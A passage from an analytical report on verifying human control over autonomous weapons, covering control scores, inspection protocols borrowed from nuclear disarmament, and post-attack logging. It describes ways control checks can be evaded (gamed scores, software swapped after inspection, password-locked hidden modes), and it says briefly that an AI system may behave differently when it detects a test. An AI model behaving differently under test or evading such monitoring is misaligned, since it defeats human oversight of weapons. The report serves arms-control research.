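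| A program selects and attacks alone | Nowhere |

The first two levels are the default, and states would have to agree internationally on each exception. Weapons that loiter, learn or operate in swarms are less predictable, which counts against granting them an exception.

The British Brimstone missile is a borderline case. In one mode, it searches for targets inside a box the operator draws on the map. Amoroso and Tamburrini would not make an exception for this mode, because the missile, not the operator, decides what to hit. They report that the mode was incompatible with British rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and that in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a person select the target by laser. They accept a salvo of missiles that divide the tanks in one specific column among themselves, because a person chose the column. The GGE's chair made a similar distinction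 in September between a particular formation and a category of targets.

The five levels describe who does what, but not how well they do it. A person who approves every target without looking at it still satisfies the third level, so a standard that used these levels would also need to measure performance.

### The case for a common floor

Exceptions for defensive weapons assume that their mistakes matter less. The Patriot is a defensive system, and its failures contributed to three deaths in 2003. Amoroso and Tamburrini themselves cite those accidents as an example of excessive trust in automation. A veto gives friendly pilots little protection if operators are unlikely to use it in time.

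Weapons also change owners and uses. In its August working paper, the ICRC warned that states and armed groups may acquire, modify or misuse autonomous weapons designed to attack people, and that police forces may use them. A drone may pass a lenient test because its maker intends it to guard an airbase, then later patrol a city for another government. If all drones had to meet the same minimum score, the buyer would at least know that this one had met it.

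As a minimum, the ICRC asked states to ban autonomous weapons triggered by the presence of people, and to limit the targets of all others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Earlier drafts contained the second restriction, but the July 2026 draft did not. Both rules would apply regardless of a weapon's score. An inspector could check part of the first by testing a weapon with human-shaped dummies.

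Diplomats had already moved towards a requirement that varies with context. The December 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate" human judgement and control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the GGE's chair asked delegations in 2025 which contextual factors should determine how much control is needed and when. A schedule of different minimum scores would have to specify those factors in detail.

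### Minima by weapon type and setting

Nayak and colleagues offer a formula for a minimum that varies with the target. It goes with their weighted score for cyber weapons, in which override has a weight of 0.30:

minimum = 0.70 × p + 0.30 × (1 − 1/R)

Here p is the probability that the most civilian-like target is in fact civilian, and R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm. The researchers set R at 15 and acknowledge that no court has adopted that figure. The minimum for two kinds of target is then:

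p = 0.85: 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 14/15 = 0.875

p = 1: 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 14/15 = 0.98

Their hypothetical defensive system, which scores 0.91, passes if p is no higher than 0.90. None of the systems they scored passes against wholly civilian targets, which they regard as the legal principle of distinction in numerical form. But a minimum score cannot replace a prohibition, because a system with a perfect score of 1 would pass even against a hospital, and IHL forbids attacks on civilian objects however well the attacker controls the weapon.

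The formula also gives states an incentive to underestimate p. The hypothetical system fails if the state puts p at 0.95, which makes the minimum 0.945, but passes if the state puts p at 0.85. Defensive systems are another problem because many are designed without a real-time override. Nayak and colleagues consider a separate threshold for them, with less weight on override and more on prediction and audit, but recognise that somebody would have to choose those weights too.

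States could reduce disputes over a weapon's purpose by classifying weapons by what they can do, as the GGE did in its characterisation. A long-range drone with a search program can search for targets in a distant town, but a gun bolted to a ship's deck cannot, whatever its owner intends. Each weapon would have to meet the strictest minimum score among the settings it can reach. This would be hard on a navy that flies such drones only over open water, because a software limit on where they fly would not exempt them if the navy could change the software after the test.

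Networks complicate this solution. Sari points out on EJIL: Talk! that sensors may fall within the GGE's characterisation simply because they can contribute to an attack. A radar that serves both a ship's gun and a group of attack drones might then belong to two weapon systems with different minimum scores.

Whatever minimum they choose, negotiators must decide who bears the risk of measurement error. In the earlier example of laboratory comparisons, results from different laboratories had a standard deviation of 0.067. Suppose the minimum is 0.80 and the errors are normally distributed. If the treaty requires 95% confidence that a weapon passes, the weapon needs a measured score of about 0.80 + 1.645 × 0.067 = 0.91. If accusers instead need 95% confidence that it fails, they can accuse only when the measured score is below about 0.69. The first rule suits a government that approves its own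 weapons and can be cautious. The second is more realistic between rivals, given the damage that doubtful accusations did under the nuclear test limit.

The most workable combination is probably a short list of prohibitions for all weapons, a common minimum score for obeying abort orders whenever a weapon can receive them, and higher minimum scores for weapons that can search for targets near civilians. States would still argue about the boundaries, but they would not have to choose between banning ships' guns and permitting poorly controlled drones over towns.

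### Raising the score without improving control

A state that fails a test can improve the weapon, retrain its crews or, most easily, change how the score is calculated. A larger allowance for irreversible action raises the score, as an earlier example showed, and can also change what a drone is allowed to do. If the drone has used 4 units, doubling the allowance from 5 to 10 raises the irreversibility component from 0.2 to 0.6. If the other components are higher, a drone that was only allowed to hold position and protect itself is then allowed to continue its mission under closer monitoring.

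Sahoo's response levels give even an honest commander a reason to inflate the allowance. Once a drone has used more than 40% of the allowance, the component falls below 0.6 and the software freezes the rest. A commander who expects a mission to need 5 units must therefore set the allowance to at least 5/0.4 = 12.5 units.

Other constants offer similar opportunities.

| Change | Component before | Component after |
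|---|---|---|
| Raise the maximum time between synchronisations from 60 to 240 minutes, 45 minutes after the last one | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Lower the correction target from 1.0 to 0.6, for a drone that makes 60% of each correction | 0.60 | 1.00 |

An inspector who receives only the component scores sees an improvement, but if the inspector also receives the allowance and units used, they can recalculate the score with a common allowance. Even if the standard fixes all the constants, a state can still give its actions lower irreversibility ratings, and an inspector could detect this only by examining the actions themselves.

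Operators can also raise a score by approving everything. Suppose 2% of the targets a program proposes are wrong. An operator who approves all of them without looking makes the right decision 98% of the time but stops none of the mistakes. An inspector reading the log would see that a named person had approved every attack. Approvals within two or three seconds would be suspicious, but a lack of rejections might only mean that the program was accurate.

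Testers can tell careful operators from careless ones by planting wrong targets, but operators are likely to take more care while inspectors watch. Sahoo's control probes check whether the machine still follows commands, and an army could check its operators similarly by adding occasional wrong targets to routine training. It could then show inspectors several months of results, though the inspectors would have to trust those records. Amoroso and Tamburrini would also require weapons to show operators understandable information about the target and the reasons for a proposed attack, because an operator who sees only a prompt to fire has nothing to check.

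A specially trained test crew is harder to detect because its performance is real. Suppose the minimum requires operators to stop 90% of planted mistakes, such as attacks on the wrong targets. If the test crew stops 95% and ordinary crews stop 70%, the inspector sees a passing score and an accurate record. Inspectors would need to test several crews, picked from different units at short notice, to find the difference, and the host could still have moved its best operators into those units. But if the host gives every crew the same training, the higher score reflects better control.

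### A public minimum and secret thresholds

Sahoo proposes hiding and varying the thresholds so that enemies cannot easily force a system into a restricted mode. This conflicts with a treaty standard, because a treaty party cannot tell whether a rival has met a secret threshold. Yet Sahoo is concerned that an enemy might, besides supplying false sensor data, make a trustworthy source look compromised or make healthy drones appear to malfunction so that their commander isolates them.

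States could try to satisfy both needs with a public minimum score and a secret margin above it. Suppose a treaty requires every armed drone to suspend attacks when its score falls below 0.40. For each mission, a state secretly picks a threshold at random between 0.45 and 0.60. The state always complies with the treaty, and an enemy does not know exactly how far it must lower the score to make the drone suspend its attack.

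The margin makes the enemy less certain of the result of manipulating the score, but it also makes the drone easier to restrict. An enemy that can lower the score to 0.50 succeeds whenever the secret threshold is above 0.50, which is two times in three. The same manipulation would never succeed against a drone that suspends attacks only at the public floor. An enemy that can push the score below 0.40 succeeds in either case.

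States could also share the thresholds in confidence with a neutral inspectorate. This would work better than giving them to a rival's inspectors, but a leak would expose every drone that used them. After a leak, the state could change the thresholds, but the inspectorate would have to approve the new ones.

A cleaner solution is to keep the CQS out of the treaty minimum. The treaty could set public limits for trial results, such as the share of abort orders that a drone obeys and how quickly it breaks off an attack. Each state would keep its own secret thresholds for restricting a drone during a mission. An enemy that knows a drone breaks off within two seconds of a genuine order gains little unless it can forge the order. However, the treaty would no longer guarantee that software restricts a drone when control deteriorates, which is the main purpose of Sahoo's score. Inspectors could recover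 part of that guarantee by degrading control in a trial and checking that the drone suspends its attacks before control falls to a publicly set minimum.

Even this check would suit some weapons better than others. An attack drone that wrongly suspends its attacks misses a target, but a missile-defence gun that shuts down because an enemy has manipulated its score leaves the ship undefended. A navy is therefore unlikely to accept a public minimum score for the gun unless the restricted mode hands control to the crew instead of switching the gun off.

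## Testing another state's system without exposing its secrets

A state may promise that its drones break off an attack within two seconds of an order, but a rival has little reason to believe the figure unless inspectors can check it. A thorough check would also reveal sensitive information, because recordings of a few hundred trials would show how far away the drone's camera can recognise a vehicle, which kinds of jamming delay an order, and how the crew behaves when something goes wrong. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this the transparency-security tradeoff. They consider it particularly severe for weapons, because an adversary could in theory use nearly any detail of a design to work out countermeasures.

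Nuclear disarmament poses the same dilemma. Inspectors want proof that a state is dismantling a real warhead and not a dummy, but the state will not let them see how the warhead works. According to *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018), concern about leaks has kept warhead authentication out of practical use for more than fifty years. By that paper's criteria, a good procedure accepts genuine warheads, rejects fakes and reveals no secrets. A test of human control would have to meet the same requirements.

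### An inspection in six steps

The following procedure combines existing techniques, mostly from nuclear disarmament and cryptography, but no treaty prescribes it. Suppose a treaty requires every armed drone to break off its attack within two seconds of an abort order.

1. The host state declares the type of drone, its software version and the conditions in which it meets the limit.
2. The host computes a hash of the complete software in front of the inspectors, who keep the hash.
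3. The two sides draw test scenarios at random from an agreed pool, using numbers they committed to in advance.
4. The host's crew flies the scenarios at the host's range while the inspectors are present.
5. An instrument that both sides designed reads the measurements and shows only a green light for a pass or a red one for a failure.
6. Months later, inspectors pick a drone from an ordinary unit and compare the hash of its software with the one they kept.

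### Declaring the drone and finding a genuine one

Inspectors can only confirm what the host has declared, so if the declaration is vague, the test will be too. Norway and the United Kingdom learned this in a joint research programme on warhead dismantlement that began in 2007. In a 2010 exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, the British hosts had instructions to put security first. They gave the Norwegian inspectors no building plans and would not discuss how the warhead containers were built. According to the two countries' report, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the inspectors could not tell whether the host might fake a measurement, and they left without a suitable inspection strategy.

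A drone's declaration would therefore have to include, besides a name and a photograph, the greatest distance and the heaviest jamming at which the two-second limit holds. Both figures would be useful to an enemy. The host could reveal less by declaring a modest common standard that the drone comfortably exceeds, but the declaration would then prove less.

Inspectors then need to know that the drone they are inspecting is the kind the army uses. Disarmament specialists call this the initialization problem, and the Norwegian and British teams did not solve it. One answer, in *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017), is to take a reference warhead at random from a deployed missile during a surprise visit, since a state whose security depends on its missiles will have put real warheads on them.

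Inspectors could similarly take a drone from a unit on duty, but the reasoning is weaker because a drone whose software obeys its operators can still fight, while a missile with a dummy warhead is useless. A state could give obedient drones to the units that inspectors may visit and keep the others elsewhere, without losing much military strength.

### Identifying software by its hash

A hash function turns a file into a short code. A common one, SHA-256, produces 64 characters whether the file is a single page or a large AI model, and changing one letter of the file produces a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct the file from the code or to create a second file with the same code. The inspectors could therefore take the code home without learning how the drone finds targets.

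Matching hashes show that the tested and fielded copies of the software are identical, but not what the software can do. If the program has a hidden mode that a password switches on, both copies will have it and their hashes will still match. Harack and colleagues mention password-locked capabilities as a reason inspectors may need to assess the algorithms themselves, which is much more intrusive than comparing hashes.

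The hash also has to come from the memory that the drone actually uses, because a drone could be rigged to display the approved hash while running another program. Either side could supply a reader for the memory chip, but the host would fear that the inspectors' reader was copying the software, and the inspectors would fear that the host's reader always displayed the expected hash. Harack and colleagues describe hardware that could prove which model a device has loaded, but they regard it as speculative for weapons.

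The hash must cover everything that affects the result, including sensor software, target descriptions and settings. If it left out the settings file, a state could change "wait for approval" to "attack" without altering the code.

### Drawing scenarios that neither side can choose

Drawing the test scenarios at random, by a method neither side can rig, prevents the host from choosing easy ones and the inspectors from designing each one to probe a suspected weakness.

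Suppose the pool contains 1,000 scenarios, numbered from 0 to 999. Each side secretly picks a number, adds a long string of random characters, and gives the other a hash of the result. Without the random characters, the other side could hash all 1,000 numbers to find the match. After exchanging hashes, both sides reveal their numbers and random characters, and each checks that the other's produce the hash it received. They add the two numbers and keep the last three digits. If the host picked 417 and the inspectors picked 868, the sum is 1,285 and the crew flies scenario 285. As long as one side picked at random, the other cannot influence which scenario is chosen.

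The side that reveals its number last learns the outcome first, and might claim to have lost the number if it dislikes the scenario. The rules would have to count a missing number as a failed test if the host doesn't reveal it, and as a forfeited test if the inspectors don't. For several hundred trials, the two sides could combine much longer numbers in the same way and use the result as the seed for a program that makes all the draws.

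The host gives the inspectors the software's hash before they draw the scenarios, so it cannot adjust the software to suit the ones drawn. It can still practise on the whole pool, which is another reason to agree on rules for generating scenarios instead of a fixed list.

### Visitors at a weapons site

Managed access is a set of agreed procedures that let outsiders into a secret place while limiting what they see. Norway and Britain tried it in a 2009 exercise with an invented treaty and a mock bomb. They swapped their real roles, so Norway played Torland, a nuclear-armed state dismantling the bomb, and Britain played Luvania, a state without nuclear weapons that sent the inspectors. Radioactive cobalt was used in place of plutonium.

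*The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes the precautions. Torland checked the inspectors' identities, took away their phones and watches, and searched the inspectors with a metal detector. Escorts followed them, and covers hid sensitive objects. Torland's staff took all the measurements inside the secure area, using Torland's equipment, while the inspectors supervised. Torland also supplied note pads with numbered pages, which its staff read before the inspectors left.

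The inspectors relied partly on seals to show that nobody had opened a container or a door. They mixed glitter into an adhesive, applied it to each seal and photographed the random pattern, which the host could not easily reproduce. Some seals later peeled off the painted walls. The host also had trouble supervising the inspectors, who sometimes outnumbered its staff, and a few had the chance to take measurements unsupervised.

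At a drone range, the host could cover the sensors, keep the inspectors away from the crew's screens and choose terrain that reveals little about its war plans. The inspectors could film the drone from a distance and time its response. But covers can also hide cheating. The Luvanian team worried about radioactive sources under the shrouds, and drone inspectors would have to worry about a second radio link through which a hidden expert corrects the drone's mistakes. They could listen for the extra signal, but they would also record the frequencies the drone uses.

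Observations that are harmless on their own can also reveal sensitive information when combined. For example, the time, place and angle of each turn could together show where the radio link begins to fail. Norway and the United Kingdom suggest that a host might agree to requests only in principle until it has seen all of them.

Most of the practical experience comes from allies. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Joint U.S.-U.K. Report on Technical Cooperation for Arms Control* (2017) covers 15 years of joint work, including several managed-access exercises. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes one from 2010 and 2011 in which the two countries played fictional nuclear powers that negotiated the instruments and rules before a visit. These exercises show that the procedures can work when both sides want them to, but a host that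 wanted to deceive its visitors would have been a harder test. In a 2009 exercise, the inspectors called their host's cooperation exemplary, and both teams reported high confidence despite obvious weaknesses in the procedures.

### A green light or a red one

An information barrier is an instrument that measures something secret and displays only whether the result meets an agreed condition. The Norwegian and British version has a radiation detector and an electronic unit. A green light means a sealed container holds the declared material, and a red light means it holds too little or none. The unit then deletes the measurements.

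The difficulty is building an instrument that both sides trust. The host fears that the instrument will secretly store or transmit data, while the inspectors fear that it will indicate a pass whatever is in the container. Norway and Britain jointly designed theirs from ordinary commercial parts. Before a measurement, the inspectors can ask the host to replace any module with a spare, and they can take the removed module away to examine it. Afterwards, they can examine every module except the one that processed the data.

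The barrier worked all four times it was used in the 2009 exercise, and the teams later adapted it for real plutonium. It now checks whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes exceeds a threshold, and the teams tried it on samples at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012. They also wrote its software in two programming languages to see which version was easier for inspectors to check. They still describe the device as a research tool that would be difficult to use in a real inspection.

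*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) notes that nobody can currently inspect modern digital hardware completely, because its features are smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre. So the researchers built a barrier from analogue circuits instead. It rejected a fake made of depleted uranium and accepted genuine highly enriched uranium without revealing other information about the isotopes. However, engineers must change the circuit whenever they want to measure something else.

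An analogue timer could check a two-second limit in a similar way, by starting when the crew transmits the order and stopping when the drone turns away. It could not show whether the drone had abandoned the attack or was circling for another approach. Determining that would take a more complicated program, which would be harder for both sides to inspect.

Even a single pass/fail light can leak information if inspectors may change the time limit and repeat the test. If a drone always breaks off after 1.3 seconds, for example, they could find that figure by trying different limits.

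| Limit tested | Light | What the inspectors now know |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | Green | At most 2 seconds |
| 1 second | Red | Between 1 and 2 seconds |
| 1.5 seconds | Green | Between 1 and 1.5 seconds |
| 1.25 seconds | Red | Between 1.25 and 1.5 seconds |
| 1.375 seconds | Green | Between 1.25 and 1.375 seconds |

After five lights, the inspectors know the time to within an eighth of a second, so the treaty would have to fix the limit and the number of tests. It would also have to specify whether the inspectors may watch the drone. They don't need the barrier for the timing if they can film every trial, but they depend on it entirely if they see none. They might watch a small random share of the trials to check that the light matches what happened, and rely on the barrier for the rest.

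*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) points out that the list of properties a warhead barrier checks may be incomplete, so a fake could have them all. Similarly, if each trial ended five minutes after a drone broke off its attack, the test would miss a drone that broke off promptly but started a new attack after ten minutes.

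### Research on verifying AI agreements

In recent research, Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but could do so after five years of serious effort. They are less optimistic about rules on AI-enabled weapons, rating verification as "very limited" now and "limited" after the same effort. They also consider several things that a host might prove about a weapon before anyone uses it.

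| What the host would prove | Possible method | Assessment by Harack and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The AI cannot reach certain functions, such as firing | Show inspectors the hardware and its documents | Technically possible, but states may not tolerate it |
| The weapon lacks the hardware for full autonomy | Show the limits of its computing power, memory or electricity supply | Technically possible, but states may not tolerate it |
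| The approved AI model is the one on board | Read the model's fingerprint, or lock the model to the hardware | Speculative; the simplest version might take several years |

For data centres, Harack and colleagues propose a neutral facility that rival states would build and guard together. One state would supply its secret software and the other its secret tests, and only the results would leave the facility. Such a facility could run simulated trials of human control over a drone without revealing the drone's software to the inspectors or their test scenarios to the state being inspected. It could not show how a real drone copes with wind and jamming, and Harack and colleagues are not yet sure that states can build one securely enough.

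*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification for large-scale AI. Three depend on equipment: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are national intelligence, whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff, which states could start using fairly soon. A determined cheat could probably get round the equipment until researchers make substantial progress.

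The six layers cover activities that occupy thousands of advanced chips for months, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes. Whistleblowers and interviews are the most useful layers for these smaller systems, because a technician who loads unapproved software before a battle knows about it and could disclose it. How well these two methods work depends on how many people take part and how loyal they are. Replacing the software on 500 drones by hand might involve dozens of technicians, while a radio update might involve three.

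In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most necessary for treaties were also the least mature. For example, a mechanism inside a chip to count its calculations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. A treaty concluded in the next few years therefore could not rely on comparable hardware in drones from the start.

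### Replacing the software after the inspectors leave

The strongest objection to the procedure is that a state can load different software within minutes of passing the test. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, supports a ban on autonomous weapons but accepts this objection. He argues that armed forces would consider an inspection of a drone's control software far too intrusive, and that even if they allowed one, they could upload a version capable of autonomous attack soon afterwards. He concludes that confirming in advance that a drone cannot attack autonomously is "virtually impossible", and proposes checking hashed records of attacks after they occur instead.

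Comparing hashes in the field only partly answers this, because a state can put the approved software back before the inspectors arrive. Suppose an army has loaded unapproved software on 500 drones, restoring each one takes ten minutes, and technicians can work on ten at a time. They can restore them all in a little over eight hours. If the inspectors give a day's notice, they will find nothing wrong. If they give two hours' notice, 380 drones will still have the unapproved software when they arrive, and the chance that five drones picked at random all look correct is less than one in a thousand. But if the army can update every drone by radio at once, two hours' notice is more than enough to restore them all.

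The objection is hardest to answer in war, when an army has the most to gain from removing restrictions and inspectors are least likely to be there. A passed test then shows only that the state has a version of the software that obeys orders, not that its drones are using it. A failed test is more informative, because a drone that cannot break off an attack in time with a prepared crew and software the host chose for the test is unlikely to do better in battle.

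### Deciding which updates need a new test

Honest states change their software too, to correct faults or to counter a new kind of jamming. A hash cannot distinguish a corrected spelling mistake in a menu from a new rule for choosing targets, because either change produces a completely different hash. If every change required a new test of 299 trials at ten minutes each, a weekly update would mean about 50 hours of flying a week. An army at war would ignore the testing requirement or stop correcting faults.

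The host could instead hash each part of the software separately, and repeat the full test only after changes to the parts that choose targets, carry out orders or stop attacks. A new map would then need no test. But the parts can affect each other. A more elaborate target-recognition program might delay an abort order by occupying the processor, even if the abort code is unchanged. A short set of abort trials after every update would catch some of these effects. Inspectors could also examine a random sample of the changes the host has declared minor.

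Agents based on language models are harder to fit into this scheme because their behaviour depends on what they have read, including the orders for a particular mission. Sahoo gives the example of an agent that responds less well to corrections after hours of contaminated data. Nobody has updated its software, so its hash could be the same throughout. A standard could require the agent to start each mission from the tested state, with an empty memory, and require some trials to begin after hours of operation.

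An AI system may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, so good results under inspection do not guarantee the same behaviour in service.

### Locks, logs and unannounced visits

Hardware could make replacement harder. A chip might be designed to run only programs with a valid digital licence, which the inspectorate would issue after a test. Harack and colleagues note that reliable licensing systems for chips do not yet exist. Requiring several states to approve each licence would also create two risks, neither of which an army is likely to accept. Any of those states could block an urgent update during a war, and an enemy could do the same by destroying one of the places where they kept their keys.

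Another possibility is to lock one model permanently to one device, so that neither works without the other. That would prevent unapproved replacements but also all updates, which Harack and colleagues call a major technical and political issue. A less restrictive version uses a secret key that exists only inside the drone's chip. Both sides would watch the approved model being loaded, and the chip would encrypt it. Inspectors could later check its fingerprint without being able to read the model.

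These locks don't help if a mechanic can remove the chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers extending tamper-resistant monitoring hardware from data centres to drones. It leaves open how to stop a state from fitting an unrestricted chip if war breaks out, and how others could check the installation without learning too much about the rest of the drone. It suggests that verification might still be stable if both sides want it and each can respond in kind when the other stops complying.

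Hardware could record a replacement of the program instead of preventing it. A log whose entries cannot be erased would show that a drone had run another program in March, even if technicians restored the approved version before the inspectors came in April. Ansari argues that AI hardware in general should reveal tampering, as nuclear safeguards do, because no equipment can withstand every attack by a state. A damaged log would give the inspectors a reason to ask questions, but it wouldn't prove cheating, since a hard landing could also damage it, and the glitter seals in Norway came off by themselves.

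Unannounced visits would work well with such a log, because inspectors would no longer have to arrive before technicians could restore the software. The visits would still reveal where the drones are and how many each unit has. Armies might accept that in peacetime for a few declared bases, and a state that repeatedly refused entry would at least attract suspicion.

The most durable approach may be to test a part of the drone that software cannot change. Engineers could add a separate circuit that disconnects the warhead when it receives an abort signal, whatever the main program is doing. Inspectors would examine and test the circuit, and the host could still update the drone's software as often as it liked. A state could rewire its drones after the inspection, but rewiring 500 drones takes longer than sending a software update and leaves physical traces. The circuit would guarantee only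 that an abort order works if it arrives, so it would not help if the enemy is jamming the radio or if nobody is watching to send the order.

In wartime, a drone may be inspected only if it crashes and the opposing side recovers it. Harack and colleagues suggest that an ideal mechanism would let investigators read the model's fingerprint from wreckage without recovering the model itself. The captor would have a motive to lie about the result, so a neutral laboratory would have to repeat the reading. Many attack drones explode on their targets and would leave little to read.

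## Checking human control after an attack

A state can change a drone's software after an inspection, so Mark Gubrud, then at Princeton University, and the German physicist Jürgen Altmann proposed checking attacks that have already happened. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, start from a treaty under which a person must select every target and decide on every attack by a robotic weapon, with an exception for supervised defences against incoming missiles and shells, where people cannot react in time. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, explains that inspectors may never be able to prove that a weapon has no autonomous mode, but they may be able to establish that a person controlled a particular use of force.

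That rule is stricter than many governments would accept. Israel, for instance, holds that a state may exercise its judgment before launch.

### Two records of one attack

The crew's console would record what the operator saw, the commands the operator gave, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. It would also record codes for the operator and the responsible commander, who might each carry a physical key needed to operate the weapon. The weapon would separately record when it fired. The state that owns the weapon would keep both records.

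A "glass box" at each end would compute a hash of the record there and store the hash with the time. It is called a glass box, in contrast to a "black box", because anyone may study its hardware and software. Gubrud and Altmann call the console's hash and time stamp a use-of-force identifier. The table follows an invented attack in which a drone fires a small missile at a lorry.

| Time | Event | Where the data goes |
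|---|---|---|
| 14:02:01.0 | The lorry appears on the operator's screen | Console record |
| 14:02:10.0 | The operator orders the attack | Console record; hash and time in the console's glass box |
| 14:02:10.6 | The missile leaves the drone | Drone's record; hash and time in the drone's glass box |
| 14:02:11.0 | The console sends its identifier to the drone | Drone's glass box |
| Weeks later | Inspectors copy the contents of both glass boxes | Treaty organisation |
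| Months later | The state hands over the original records on request | Treaty organisation, which hashes them again and compares the codes |

The treaty organisation holds only times and hashes until it asks for the original records, so anyone who broke into its database would learn almost nothing about the fighting. Inspectors could collect the hashes on visits, or the state could gather them on a national server for the organisation to download.

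The time stamps link the two records. If the drone's glass box recorded the shot at 14:02:09.5, the operator's order could not have caused it. The glass box also contains the console's identifier, which shows that the drone and console were in contact just after the shot, and so probably during it.

This comparison requires accurate clocks. If the drone's clock were 0.7 seconds slow, the missile would appear to have left at 14:02:09.9, and a crew that followed the rule would seem to have broken it. A dishonest state could set the drone's clock three seconds fast so that a shot the drone fired by itself at 14:02:08 would appear to follow the order. Engineers could detect this by having the drone's glass box record when the console's identifier arrived, because the radio message would appear to have taken more than three seconds.

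A drone that explodes on its target would destroy its glass box. Altmann therefore proposes that the drone send its data to the control station immediately before the attack, and that the station compute and store both hashes. But investigators would then have only one glass box and could not compare it with a second.

### Choosing which attacks to examine

In the 2013 version of the scheme, the organisation could ask for the original records when it had enough evidence to suspect an autonomous attack. A year later, Gubrud added the option of a quota of random checks, and Altmann's 2024 version includes both methods. The organisation would wait until the records no longer mattered to the fighting, which might take months but probably not much more than a year. It might suspect an autonomous attack if a weapon reacted too fast, or if a swarm split into more independent groups than the army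 could plausibly have operators for.

Random checks let the organisation draw conclusions about attacks that nobody suspected. If 5% of a state's attacks break the rule, checking 59 randomly chosen records gives a 95% chance of finding at least one breach, by the same arithmetic as for laboratory trials without a failure. If 1% do, the organisation needs 299 records for the same chance. These sample sizes are almost the same whether the army carried out ten thousand attacks or a million.

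These figures assume that investigators recognise every breach from its record. If they recognise only some, they need more records.

| Share of attacks that break the rule | Investigators recognise every breach | They recognise half | They recognise one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 1,497 |

Random checks are unlikely to find a single terrible mistake. If one attack in 10,000 hit a wedding party without any human decision, a sample of 299 would have about a 3% chance of including it. Random checks also work badly when one unit commits all the breaches. Suppose an army has 20 brigades that carry out equal numbers of attacks, and only one breaks the rule, in 5% of its attacks. Then only 0.25% of the army's attacks are breaches, and a sample of 299 has a 53% chance of including one. If a deserter named the brigade, a sample of 59 of its records would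 have a 95% chance of including a breach.

The organisation also needs a rule for missing records, because some will be lost when shells destroy control stations. If a state may lose 5% of its records without penalty, it can hide breaches in 5% of its attacks by deliberately losing those records. Requiring a second copy at another site would make such losses harder to excuse.

### Adding control metrics to the records

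The original scheme would help establish whether a person ordered an attack, but not how well that person could control the weapon. A log of control metrics could supply some of this information. Neither Gubrud and Altmann nor Sahoo proposes combining the two, so what follows extends the original scheme.

Sahoo requires a review after any incident in which the Control Quality Score falls below 0.6. Investigators would use logs of how the agent interpreted its orders, where its beliefs came from and when it last synchronised with its operator. But national regulators would conduct or oversee the review, and international bodies would receive only anonymised data. If a glass box hashed the logs during the mission, outsiders who later obtained them could check that nobody had rewritten them.

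Like laboratory reports, the log should contain measurements as well as scores.

| Entry in the log | What investigators could calculate |
|---|---|
| When a target appeared and when the operator ordered the attack | Time the operator took to decide, which was nine seconds for the lorry |
| Each correction and the drone's movements before and after it | How much of the correction the drone carried out |
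| Each abort order and the drone's response | Share of abort orders that the drone obeyed, and how quickly |
| Each synchronisation | Time since the operator last confirmed the agent's plans |

A log that covered only attacks would be misleading about how often a drone obeys abort orders. When a drone breaks off in time, it has not used force, so the original scheme creates no record. If a drone obeyed 96 of 100 abort orders, the attack records would contain only the four it did not obey. The log would have to cover whole flights, including uneventful ones. Investigators could then compare the drone's rate of obeying abort orders in war with its rate in trials before deployment. A much lower rate in war would suggest that the trials had been too easy or that the enemy had found a way to block the order.

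Some entries, such as the agent's confidence figures, would still be only as reliable as the software that wrote them.

### Reaction times and numbers of drones

In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (2025), Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London, looks for evidence that outsiders can gather without the state's help. Kallenborn argues that arms control traditionally concentrates on how states make and acquire weapons. This works for nuclear weapons because they need special materials and equipment. But building an autonomous weapon may take only basic programming skills, and hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home. Kallenborn therefore proposes monitoring how armies use their weapons and punishing violations afterwards, for example with economic sanctions.

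A very fast reaction is one sign of autonomy. Suppose a lorry drives out from under some trees and a drone turns towards it a tenth of a second later. No pilot could have seen the lorry, decided to attack and sent an order in that time. Yet the speed shows only that a computer was steering, because the pilot may have marked that lorry before it drove under the trees, then let the drone follow it. A slow reaction shows even less, because a programmer can make an autonomous drone wait three seconds before it turns. Observers also need to know when the lorry became visible to the drone, and a video filmed on the ground may not show this.

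A large number of drones is another sign of autonomy. Kallenborn considers it unlikely that people are individually controlling hundreds of drones in one attack. But an army could have programmed them all to follow fixed GPS routes, which need not involve a machine choosing targets. Drones changing their behaviour together when something unexpected happens, such as the target driving away, would be stronger evidence.

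An attack by only a few drones can still be autonomous. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how*, which draws on The Wall Street Journal, describes three Ukrainian drones that decided among themselves when to strike a Russian position. The number of drones would have given an observer no reason to suspect autonomy.

Kallenborn also suggests intercepting orders and studying an army's doctrine, training and public statements. This evidence can make an accusation of autonomous use more or less plausible, but would rarely show who or what chose the target of a particular attack.

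### Evidence from wreckage

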